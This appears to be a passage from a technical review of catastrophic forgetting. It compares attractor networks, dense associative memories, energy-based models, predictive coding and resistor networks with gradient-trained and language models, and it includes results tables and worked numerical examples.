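In *Toward Lifelong Learning in Equilibrium Propagation*, Kubo, Delanois and Bazhenov (2025) protected old tasks by adding a phase of simulated sleep after each new task. The method comes from *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, in which Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) used it in networks without loops.

For the sleep phase, Kubo and colleagues converted the trained network into one whose units send brief spikes. They fed it random spikes, with more at pixels that are bright on average in the training images. Whenever a unit fired, its connections from units that had just fired grew stronger, and its other incoming connections grew weaker. Afterwards they copied the new weights back into the original network. Sleep therefore requires only the average brightness of each pixel, not stored images.

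Kubo and colleagues compared three networks. Two had connections from the output back to the hidden layer and settled before answering. One of these learned by equilibrium propagation and the other by backpropagation through time, which traces the error back through every step of settling. The third was a standard recurrent network, with loops only inside its hidden layer. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. Each table cell shows average class-incremental accuracy, first without protection and then with sleep.

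| Data | Settling network, equilibrium propagation | Settling network, backpropagation | Standard recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24.8% → 64.7% | 20.9% → 65.4% | 20.4% → 49.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21.2% → 45.7% | 21.9% → 37.9% | 22.5% → 33.2% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 19.9% → 48.4% | 19.0% → 43.1% | 19.1% → 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33.6% → 81.3% | 20.5% → 41.1% | 19.7% → 31.7% |
| ImageNet10 | 58.2% → 77.7% | 49.1% → 70.5% | 52.4% → 64.8% |

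On the three greyscale sets, all the networks without protection scored close to the 20 percent that indicates total forgetting, and settling gave no visible advantage. On the two photograph sets, which again used features pre-trained on the same data, the network trained with equilibrium propagation remembered somewhat more of the old tasks than the others and improved a great deal with sleep.

The learning rates may explain part of that lead. For the photographs, the network trained with equilibrium propagation used a learning rate of 0.001 for its output weights and 0.08 for its input weights, while the other settling network used a rate of 0.023. These rates are not directly comparable because the two rules scale their updates differently, but changing the output weights very slowly could be enough to preserve old answers. Kubo and colleagues compare the networks mainly by their final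 averages, which do not show whether each learned the new tasks equally well.

In a smaller experiment, the network learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Accuracy on the first pair fell to about 19 percent, and all the remaining correct answers were for the digit 1. Kubo and colleagues then measured how much each output connection contributed to recognising each digit, and compared these patterns with the ones from before the second task. For the digit 0, which the network no longer recognised at all, the similarity was still 0.38, and sleep raised it to 0.62. For the digit 1, sleep raised it from 0.76 to 0.89. A network can therefore keep traces of a task even when its accuracy on that task is zero. Sleep could work from these traces, as it did in González and colleagues' model of the cortex.

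Kubo and colleagues also report that replaying stored images matched sleep only when the network kept at least 15 percent of the old data. With 2 percent, or roughly 200 images from each earlier task, their network scored 31.2 percent on MNIST, whereas Cook and colleagues got 85.6 percent from at most 128 images in all. The likely reason is that Cook and colleagues replayed old images more often, with one stored image for every new one. Kubo and colleagues seem to have added the stored images to the new data, where they made up only a few percent of the total. This suggests that frequent replay of a small set of images may work better than occasional replay of a larger one.

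The comparison with networks without loops is also less favourable than Kubo and colleagues suggest. They describe their network with sleep as comparable to or better than a feedforward network with orthogonal weight modification. That method, much like the exact projector update, confines weight changes to directions that old inputs do not use. In the figures they report, the network with sleep scored about 12 points lower on both MNIST (64.7 against 77.0 percent) and Fashion-MNIST (45.7 against 58.4), and was far ahead only on CIFAR-10. They also took the feedforward results from Tadros and colleagues' paper instead of running both kinds of network under the same conditions.

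Finally, they chose the sleep settings by searching for ones that gave high average accuracy across all five tasks, measured on images set aside from the training data. A network that met its tasks one by one could not be tuned this way. Meinert and colleagues warn that such tuning gives a learner information about tasks it has not met yet.

### Dense associative memories

If ordinary Hopfield networks forget because their memories interfere, a network with far less crosstalk might do better. A dense associative memory is such a network. It holds a set of memory vectors, each as long as the state s, and its energy is

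E = −Σ F(v·s),

where the sum runs over the memory vectors v, and v·s measures how well each matches the state. When F squares its argument, the network behaves like an ordinary Hopfield network. Steeper functions raise it to a higher power n, so good matches count for far more than partial ones. The pull that a memory exerts on the state grows roughly as the match to the power n − 1. With n at 2, a memory that matches twice as well as another pulls twice as hard. With n at 20, it pulls about 500,000 times as hard, and crosstalk from partial matches all but disappears.

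Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2016 that capacity grows accordingly. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory*, give their formula for N units as

N^(n−1) / (2 (2n − 3)!! ln N),

where the double exclamation mark means the product of all odd numbers up to 2n − 3. For 1,000 units this gives about 72 patterns with n at 2, about 24,000 with n at 3, and 4.8 million with n at 4. (The first figure is below the familiar 138 because this formula demands almost perfect recall.)

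McAlister and colleagues trained such networks on five permuted MNIST tasks in sequence. Each task had 10,000 images, a fifth of them set aside for testing. Each network had 512 memory vectors, learned by gradient descent. The state contained the pixels, a label for the task and ten units for the answer. To classify an image, the network updated only the ten answer units, and only once, so classification did not depend on the network settling over repeated updates.

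They then added the standard remedies one at a time. L2 regularisation penalises all weight changes equally, while elastic weight consolidation, memory aware synapses and synaptic intelligence penalise changes to important weights more and differ in how they estimate importance. Gradient episodic memory corrects each learning step so that it does not increase the error on stored examples from any old task, and an averaged version checks all the stored examples together. The table gives average F1 scores in percent, which are almost the same as accuracy in this test. The percentages in the first column show how much replay or comparison material each method used, relative to the size of a task.

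| Method | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.6 | 29.2 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| L2 regularisation | 58.5 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 62.6 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 82.1 |
| Memory aware synapses | 73.5 | 59.4 | 82.8 | 82.7 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 77.0 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Gradient episodic memory, 5% | 68.0 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 77.7 |
| Gradient episodic memory, 50% | 71.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 80.5 |
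| Averaged version, 5% | 69.0 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Averaged version, 50% | 71.0 | 54.4 | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| Pseudorehearsal, 5% | 42.1 | 39.8 | 53.5 | 66.7 |
| Pseudorehearsal, 50% | 39.9 | 35.8 | 52.2 | 75.4 |
| Rehearsal of stored examples, 5% | 82.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| Rehearsal of stored examples, 50% | 87.3 | 88.5 | 90.7 | 88.4 |

Without protection against forgetting, networks with steeper energy functions scored just above 26 percent, the score for total forgetting. The network with the ordinary energy function (n = 2) did slightly better. McAlister and colleagues attribute the difference to steeper networks learning new tasks faster and losing old ones faster.

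Every remedy helped, but the best choice depended on n. Pseudorehearsal, which replays material the network generates itself, was weak at low n but strong at an n of 20, where it raised the average from 27.7 to 75.4 without any stored data. At high n, the memory vectors resemble whole digits instead of fragments, so McAlister and colleagues argue that random starts settle into states much closer to the old training images. The improvement at an n of 20 is the study's best evidence that attractors can help preserve old tasks, which they do by supplying material for replay.

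The scores for elastic weight consolidation deserve some caution. McAlister and colleagues tuned the other methods on smaller tasks but had to retune elastic weight consolidation on full-size tasks, which gave it an advantage. They also stopped at five tasks because adding more made the weights increasingly unstable.

### Why a large capacity does not prevent sequential forgetting

The networks had enough room for all five tasks. With plentiful rehearsal, the same 512 vectors scored around 90 percent whatever the value of n. Overload therefore did not cause the forgetting in the unprotected networks, and the enormous capacities in the formula could not have prevented it.

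Even if a network has enough capacity to store old and new patterns together, training on the new patterns alone may not find weights that store both. McAlister and colleagues make this point with two sets of random patterns that would fit in a network together. The attractors of the first set are not guaranteed to exist after training on the second, because they are not checked during that training.

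The capacity formula also assumes that each pattern has its own memory vector. In the experiment, 40,000 training images shared 512 vectors, and gradient descent determined which ones changed. This probably explains why steeper energies made forgetting worse. The better a vector matches a new image, the more it pulls on the state and the more training changes it, in roughly the same proportion. If a vector used for an old task matches a new image twice as well as an unused vector, it changes about twice as much when n is 2 and about 500,000 times as much when n is 20. At an n of 20, training therefore overwrites the old vector and leaves the unused one almost unchanged. Penalties on changing important weights counteract this, which fits the high scores of elastic weight consolidation and memory aware synapses at that n.

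The task label did little to separate the tasks. In the three-weight example, the context signal that removed the interference made up a third of the input. Here, the labels of two tasks differ in only two of 799 entries, too few to affect the match between an image and a memory vector.

### A test that would settle the matter

A fair test would train an attractor network and a feedforward network with the same number of weights on the same tasks in the same order. It would also train both to equal accuracy on each new task before measuring forgetting, because a network can appear to forget less only because it has learned less. For example, if training on B stops when the linear unit has corrected only half its error, its weights are (0.75, −0.25) and its answer to A falls to 0.75 instead of 0.5, which is half the loss that full training would cause.

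*Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* shows how measuring too early can understate forgetting. After 400 rounds of training, a settling network seemed to have lost only 6.5 percent on an old task, but it had not finished learning the new one. When training continued until both networks had converged, the settling network and a matched network trained by backpropagation each lost about 38 percent.

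None of the larger studies includes such a control. Cook and colleagues trained only attractor networks, as did McAlister and colleagues. Kubo and colleagues compared different networks, but they used different learning rates and took the feedforward results from an earlier paper. A decisive experiment would also avoid features pre-trained on the test classes, choose all settings without access to later tasks, and train each network on all the tasks together to check that it has enough capacity for them. Plotting old-task accuracy against new-task accuracy throughout training would then give one curve for each network. If the attractor network's curve were consistently higher, it would be better at retaining old tasks. If the curves coincided, any difference in the final averages would only reflect how far each network had been trained.

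## Does the protection come from the attractors or from the learning rule?

Attractor networks can be trained by gradient descent, and most of those in the benchmark tests were, although researchers often contrast them with networks trained that way. Attractors describe how a network's activity behaves while its weights stay fixed, and gradient descent is a way to change the weights. A few studies have changed the training objective, the learning rule or the training data while keeping the rest of the network much the same. In these studies, forgetting depended mostly on what the network was trained to do and on whether the old answers were part of the training.

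### Attractor networks that use gradient descent

Hebbian learning is a case of gradient descent, which can reduce any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights. The energy of a pattern p in a Hopfield network is −½ Σ wᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ. This energy falls fastest when each weight changes in proportion to pᵢpⱼ, which is the Hebbian rule. The change doesn't depend on the current weights, so the order of training makes no difference.

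The delta rule instead reduces the squared error (pᵢ − hᵢ)² of each unit's input. Its weight changes depend on the current weights, so the order in which patterns are learned matters. Both rules are gradient descent in the same kind of network, but only the delta rule causes sequential forgetting.

Spisak and Friston's rule is also gradient descent, on the free energy of each unit. Unlike in backpropagation, each unit reduces only its own error, so no error has to pass through other units.

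Equilibrium propagation approximates the gradient of the output error, and McAlister and colleagues trained their dense associative memories by ordinary gradient descent. In predictive coding networks, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the activity also settles before the weights change. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022), these weight changes amount to gradient descent on the usual output error, calculated at the settled activity.

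If an attractor network forgets less than a feedforward one, its loops are only one possible reason. The two networks may also differ in the quantity that training reduces, the activities used to calculate the gradient, or their training data.

### What the training objective contributes

Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-Based Models for Continual Learning*, compared energy-based models with ordinary classifiers and trained both by backpropagation.

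An ordinary classifier has one output score for each label, and a softmax layer turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising the probability of one label therefore lowers the others. Suppose a classifier has learned the digits 0 and 1 and now trains on an equal mix of 2s and 3s, starting with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four labels. An image of a 2 raises the score for "2" by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each, in units of the learning rate. An image of a 3 does the same for "3". On average, each image raises the scores of the two new labels by 0.25 and lowers those of the two old ones by 0.25, so the classifier learns to stop answering "0" or "1".

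Li and colleagues' model assigns a single number, called the energy, to each pair of image and label. To classify an image, it calculates the energy for every label and chooses the label with the lowest. Training lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energy of one wrong label, chosen at random from the labels in the current batch. Training on 2s and 3s therefore never directly raises the energy of the labels "0" and "1".

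The table gives average class-incremental accuracy in percent. The 100 classes of photographs in CIFAR-100 are split into ten tasks. In this version of permuted MNIST, each of the ten tasks has its own ten labels.

| Method | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 19.9 | 17.3 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| Softmax classifier with elastic weight consolidation | 20.0 | 25.0 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
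| Energy-based model | 53.1 | 87.6 | 38.8 | 30.3 |

Li and colleagues took some of the classifier scores from earlier papers, but they used networks of similar size. They also tested which part of the model was responsible:

| Change | Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier compares only the labels in the current batch | Split MNIST | 19.9 | 45.0 |
| The same change | Split CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
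| The same change, with elastic weight consolidation | Split CIFAR-10 | 19.0 | 36.5 |
| Energy-based model pushes away every wrong label seen so far | Split CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 8.1 |
| Energy-based model receives the label at the start instead of near the end | Split CIFAR-10 | 38.8 | 13.7 |

On Split MNIST, changing the objective gave the ordinary classifier about three quarters of the energy-based model's advantage. On CIFAR-100, giving the energy-based model the usual objective removed all of its advantage. The objective is therefore a major cause of the difference, but changing it isn't always enough. On CIFAR-10, the change helped the classifier only when combined with a method that protects important weights, probably because training on new images also changes the layers that all the labels share. In the energy-based model, the label selects which image features count, much as a context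 signal would, and this may provide some of the same protection.

The energy-based model could also memorise more. With a similar number of weights, it learned random labels for 83 percent of 50,000 photographs, compared with 42 percent for the classifier. Li and colleagues suggest that this extra capacity may reduce forgetting, but it can't be the main reason, because the model still forgot almost everything on CIFAR-100 when it used the usual objective.

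When both networks could replay 1,000 stored images, the difference on Split MNIST nearly disappeared: the classifier scored 90.7 percent and the energy-based model 91.1 percent. Replay puts old and new labels in the same batches, so the classifier no longer learns to avoid predicting the old ones.

None of this involves attractors. The term "energy" is used for both this model and Hopfield networks, but this model's activity passes through once for each label and never settles. Cook and colleagues' network did settle, but they trained every output on every image, and the network forgot each old task completely.

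### Letting activity settle before the weights change

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) tested whether letting a network's activity settle during training reduces interference. Backpropagation calculates the weight changes without changing the activity. The alternative, which they call prospective configuration, holds the outputs at the correct values, lets the hidden units settle, and then changes the weights to support the new activity.

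Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, so it should lower its expectation of the sound and keep its expectation of the smell. The network has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with every weight and the input equal to 1. Both outputs start at 1, and the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

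The only error is at the sound output. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to that output and the weight from the input to the hidden unit. The second change also weakens the smell output, which was correct.

With prospective configuration, the hidden activity h first settles where it minimises the energy

½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)².

If the units are linear, this is at h = 2/3. The smell output now receives only 2/3 instead of 1, which reveals an error that did not exist before settling. The network therefore strengthens the weight to the smell output while it weakens the others, and this compensates for most of the side effect. With Song and colleagues' learning rate of 0.2, the outputs change as follows:

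| Training | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 1 | 1 |
| Backpropagation, one round | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prospective configuration, one round | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Prospective configuration, three rounds | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Prospective configuration, three rounds, no target for the smell | 0.65 | 0.74 |

One round of prospective configuration changes less than one round of backpropagation, so it is fairer to compare the second and fourth rows, where the sound has dropped by about the same amount. The smell has dropped by 0.20 with backpropagation and by 0.06 with prospective configuration. With further training, the smell falls as low as 0.76 under backpropagation before it recovers, but never below 0.93 under prospective configuration.

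The last row, where the lesson gives no information about the smell, is closer to sequential forgetting. The smell output is free to follow the hidden unit, so settling produces no error there. The smell then drops to 0.74, slightly lower than with backpropagation. In this example, prospective configuration protects the old answer only because the lesson includes it.

Song and colleagues' comparison isolates the learning rule. Given the same weights and input, a predictive coding network settles on the same prediction that a feedforward network calculates in one pass. The two networks therefore have the same output error for any set of weights, and differ only in how they change the weights. They measured interference by how directly an update moves the outputs towards their targets. In random networks with up to 25 layers of weights, backpropagation's updates became less direct as the networks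 grew deeper, while those of prospective configuration stayed much more direct. The two rules did not differ in networks without a hidden layer. The linear unit that learned A = (1, 0) and then B = (1, 1) has no hidden layer, so it would forget A just as much under either rule.

Song and colleagues also tested forgetting between two tasks that used images of clothing. One task was to classify five randomly chosen kinds, the other was to classify the remaining five, and both used the same five outputs. The network switched tasks every four weight updates, for 84 updates in all. With prospective configuration, it lost less of the other task and relearned it faster, even though they chose the best learning rate for each rule separately.

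This is evidence that the learning rule matters, but over a very short interval. The network trained on at most 128 images, in updates of 32, before it returned to the other task. In *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning*, settling brought no advantage once both networks had converged. Song and colleagues describe their mechanism as reducing interference within a single association, and they expect the brain to need other mechanisms to protect old associations from new ones.

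In equilibrium propagation, a very weak nudge to the outputs barely moves the hidden activity before the weights change, so the method approximates backpropagation. A strong nudge moves the activity first, as in prospective configuration. The same network, with the same resting states, can therefore follow either rule depending on how strongly training nudges its outputs.

### A physical network that settles and still forgets

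Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential learning and catastrophic forgetting in differentiable resistor networks*, simulated networks of resistors with two input points held at fixed voltages and one output point. In a physical network of this kind, the other voltages settle without any calculation so that the current flowing into each point equals the current flowing out. Each input leads to exactly one resting state. Ibrahim trained the networks by using gradient descent to adjust how easily each resistor conducts.

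Task A was to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). Task B reversed the two answers. In a typical network of 40 points, training on B raised the error on A from 0.081 to 0.494, while the error on B fell to 0.088. Retraining on A recovered most of the lost performance. Ten percent of the resistors accounted for 77 percent of the total change. These were mostly the resistors that had carried the most current in task A, so training changed the paths that the old task depended on.

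Settling clearly did not protect task A, but no other method could have protected it either. If both inputs are at 1 volt, every point in the network is at 1 volt. Because the network is linear, this is the sum of its responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those two outputs always add up to 1. If u is the output for (1, 0), the average squared error is (1 − u)² on task A and u² on task B, and so

√(error on A) + √(error on B) = 1.

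Ibrahim's figures fit this exactly, because the square roots of 0.494 and 0.088 are 0.703 and 0.297, which sum to 1. The best compromise, u = 0.5, has an error of 0.25 on each task. Training on both tasks together would therefore also fail, so this is a conflict between the tasks rather than sequential forgetting in the strict sense.

Ibrahim also varied the second task, giving it random targets y₁ for (1, 0) and y₂ for (0, 1). Forgetting was greatest when the second task reversed the order of the outputs, and the correlation between forgetting and y₁ − y₂ was −0.935. By the same equation, a network that learns the second task as well as it can ends with u = (1 + y₁ − y₂)/2, so the difference between the targets determines the final error on task A.

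Anchoring reduces forgetting by penalising changes to the conductances learned in task A. Ibrahim tried a uniform penalty and one that is stronger for conductances that matter more to task A. In this table, forgetting is the rise in error on task A, averaged over 20 networks.

| Anchoring | Strength of penalty | Forgetting of A | Final error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.257 | 0.192 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.192 | 0.245 |
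| Uniform | 10 | 0.036 | 0.456 |
| Weighted by importance | 1 | 0.036 | 0.458 |
| Weighted by importance | 10 | 0.005 | 0.526 |

At the same level of forgetting, the weighted and unweighted penalties leave the same error on B, although the weighted one looks ten times as effective. Because any improvement on A must worsen performance on B, this experiment can't show whether weighting would help with compatible tasks.

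The length of training had the same effect. With 300 steps on each task, networks of 40 points had a forgetting score of 0.205 and an error of 0.195 on B. With 3,000 steps, forgetting rose to 0.779 and the error on B fell to 0.013. Networks eight times as large gave nearly the same results. Scale-free networks, in which a few points have many connections, seemed to forget less than half as much as small-world networks, which combine local clusters with shortcuts. But their error on B was nearly four times as high. Ibrahim warns that low forgetting may only mean that a network learned the new task poorly.

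A different learning rule can reduce forgetting in the same kind of physical system. Ibrahim cites work by Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu, who used local updates with a threshold to confine each task's changes to part of a resistor network, which preserved several tasks learned in sequence. The network settled under both rules, but the rule determined which parts of it changed.

### Forgetting in gradient-trained networks today

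Feedforward networks can also retain old tasks if the training protects them. The best-known early method is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced. While the network learns task B, it minimises

error on B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is the value of a weight after task A, Fᵢ is its importance for task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts.

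This solves the linear-unit example. After learning A = (1, 0), the unit has weights (1, 0). Its output for A depends only on the first weight, so F is 1 for that weight and 0 for the second. The unit can then learn to output 0 for B = (1, 1) without penalty by changing only the second weight. It reaches (1, −1), which is correct for both inputs, without seeing A again.

The method works less well when the old answer depends on a combination of weights. Suppose the unit first learns to output 1 for (1, 1), with weights (0.5, 0.5), and then learns to output 0 for (1, 0). The weights (0, 1) would give both outputs. But the penalty applies to each weight separately, so nothing raises the second weight to make up for a fall in the first. With λ at 1 and half the squared error as the error on B, the weights end at (0.25, 0.5). The new answer is 0.25 instead of 0, and the old one has dropped from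 1 to 0.75.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to train one network on a series of permuted MNIST tasks with only a modest rise in errors. They also used it to train a network on ten Atari games in sequence, and the network learned to play several, whereas with plain gradient descent it never learned more than one at a time. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the method made no difference on class-incremental Split MNIST. The method did help McAlister and colleagues' dense associative memories on permuted MNIST, so its benefits do not depend on whether a network has attractors.

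Recent work on language models looks more closely at the training data. These networks generate text one piece at a time and do not settle into a stored state. Developers usually adapt them to new tasks through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce answers from an outside source, or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Both methods use gradients to update the model's weights.

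In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and achieved similar or better results on the new task. The researchers traced this to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself produces during training. Other features of reinforcement learning, such as an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model, did not explain the difference.

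*RL's Razor* (2025) separates the causes by comparing four ways of training a model on science questions. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere. One method in each pair also used wrong answers as negative examples. The two methods that used the model's own answers preserved more of its earlier abilities, with or without negative examples. The amount of forgetting could be predicted from how far the model's answer probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

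A small example shows why a model changes less when it trains on its own correct answers than when it trains on an outside source's. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 30 percent of the time and the second 1 percent. If it trains on its own correct answers, it can become fully accurate by dropping the wrong ones and keeping these two in their original proportion. The divergence from the original model is then log(1/0.31), or about 1.2. If an outside source always supplies the second answer, the model ends up equally accurate but has to move all its probability to that answer, which raises the divergence to log(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

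The model's own answers can also serve as replay material. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in the score on old tasks from when the model learned each one to the end of training. The network whose scores on two tasks fell from 98 and 96 percent to 40 and 50 percent would have a backward transfer of −52. A Qwen model with seven billion weights scored −13.93 after ordinary fine-tuning on a series of tasks. Adding replay of the model's own outputs, with a budget of 10 percent, improved this to −0.65. A budget of 1 percent gave −2.29, 46 percent less forgetting than a tuned version of ordinary replay.

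These scores cannot be compared with those of the small attractor networks, because the language models had already learned from enormous amounts of text. But the scores weaken one argument for attractors. Attractors helped McAlister and colleagues' networks by supplying material for replay, and a language model can generate such material without attractors.

Meinert and colleagues report that no general solution to catastrophic forgetting has emerged for agents that learn continually from rewards. They distinguish forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning anything new the longer it has been trained.

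When a network starts a new task, its performance on the old one drops even with constant replay of the old task, and then recovers. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026), a news article about research at Groningen and Leuven, describes this "stability gap". The researchers propose looking for the same effect in people.

The linear unit shows the gap too. Suppose it starts with weights (1, 0), with A already correct, and then trains on A and B together in very small steps. At first only B has an error, so both weights fall. The answer to A drops to about 0.73 before the error on A becomes large enough to pull it back, then returns to 1 as the weights approach (1, −1). Gradient descent doesn't follow the straight path from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which would have kept the answer to A at 1 throughout.

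A score taken only at the end of training would not show this drop. A unit that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds 0.5 would also hide it, because 0.73 is still above the threshold. Many attractor networks have such thresholds, so they could appear to avoid temporary forgetting even while their margins shrink and recover in the same way. A fair comparison would therefore need to track the margins during training as well as the final answers.
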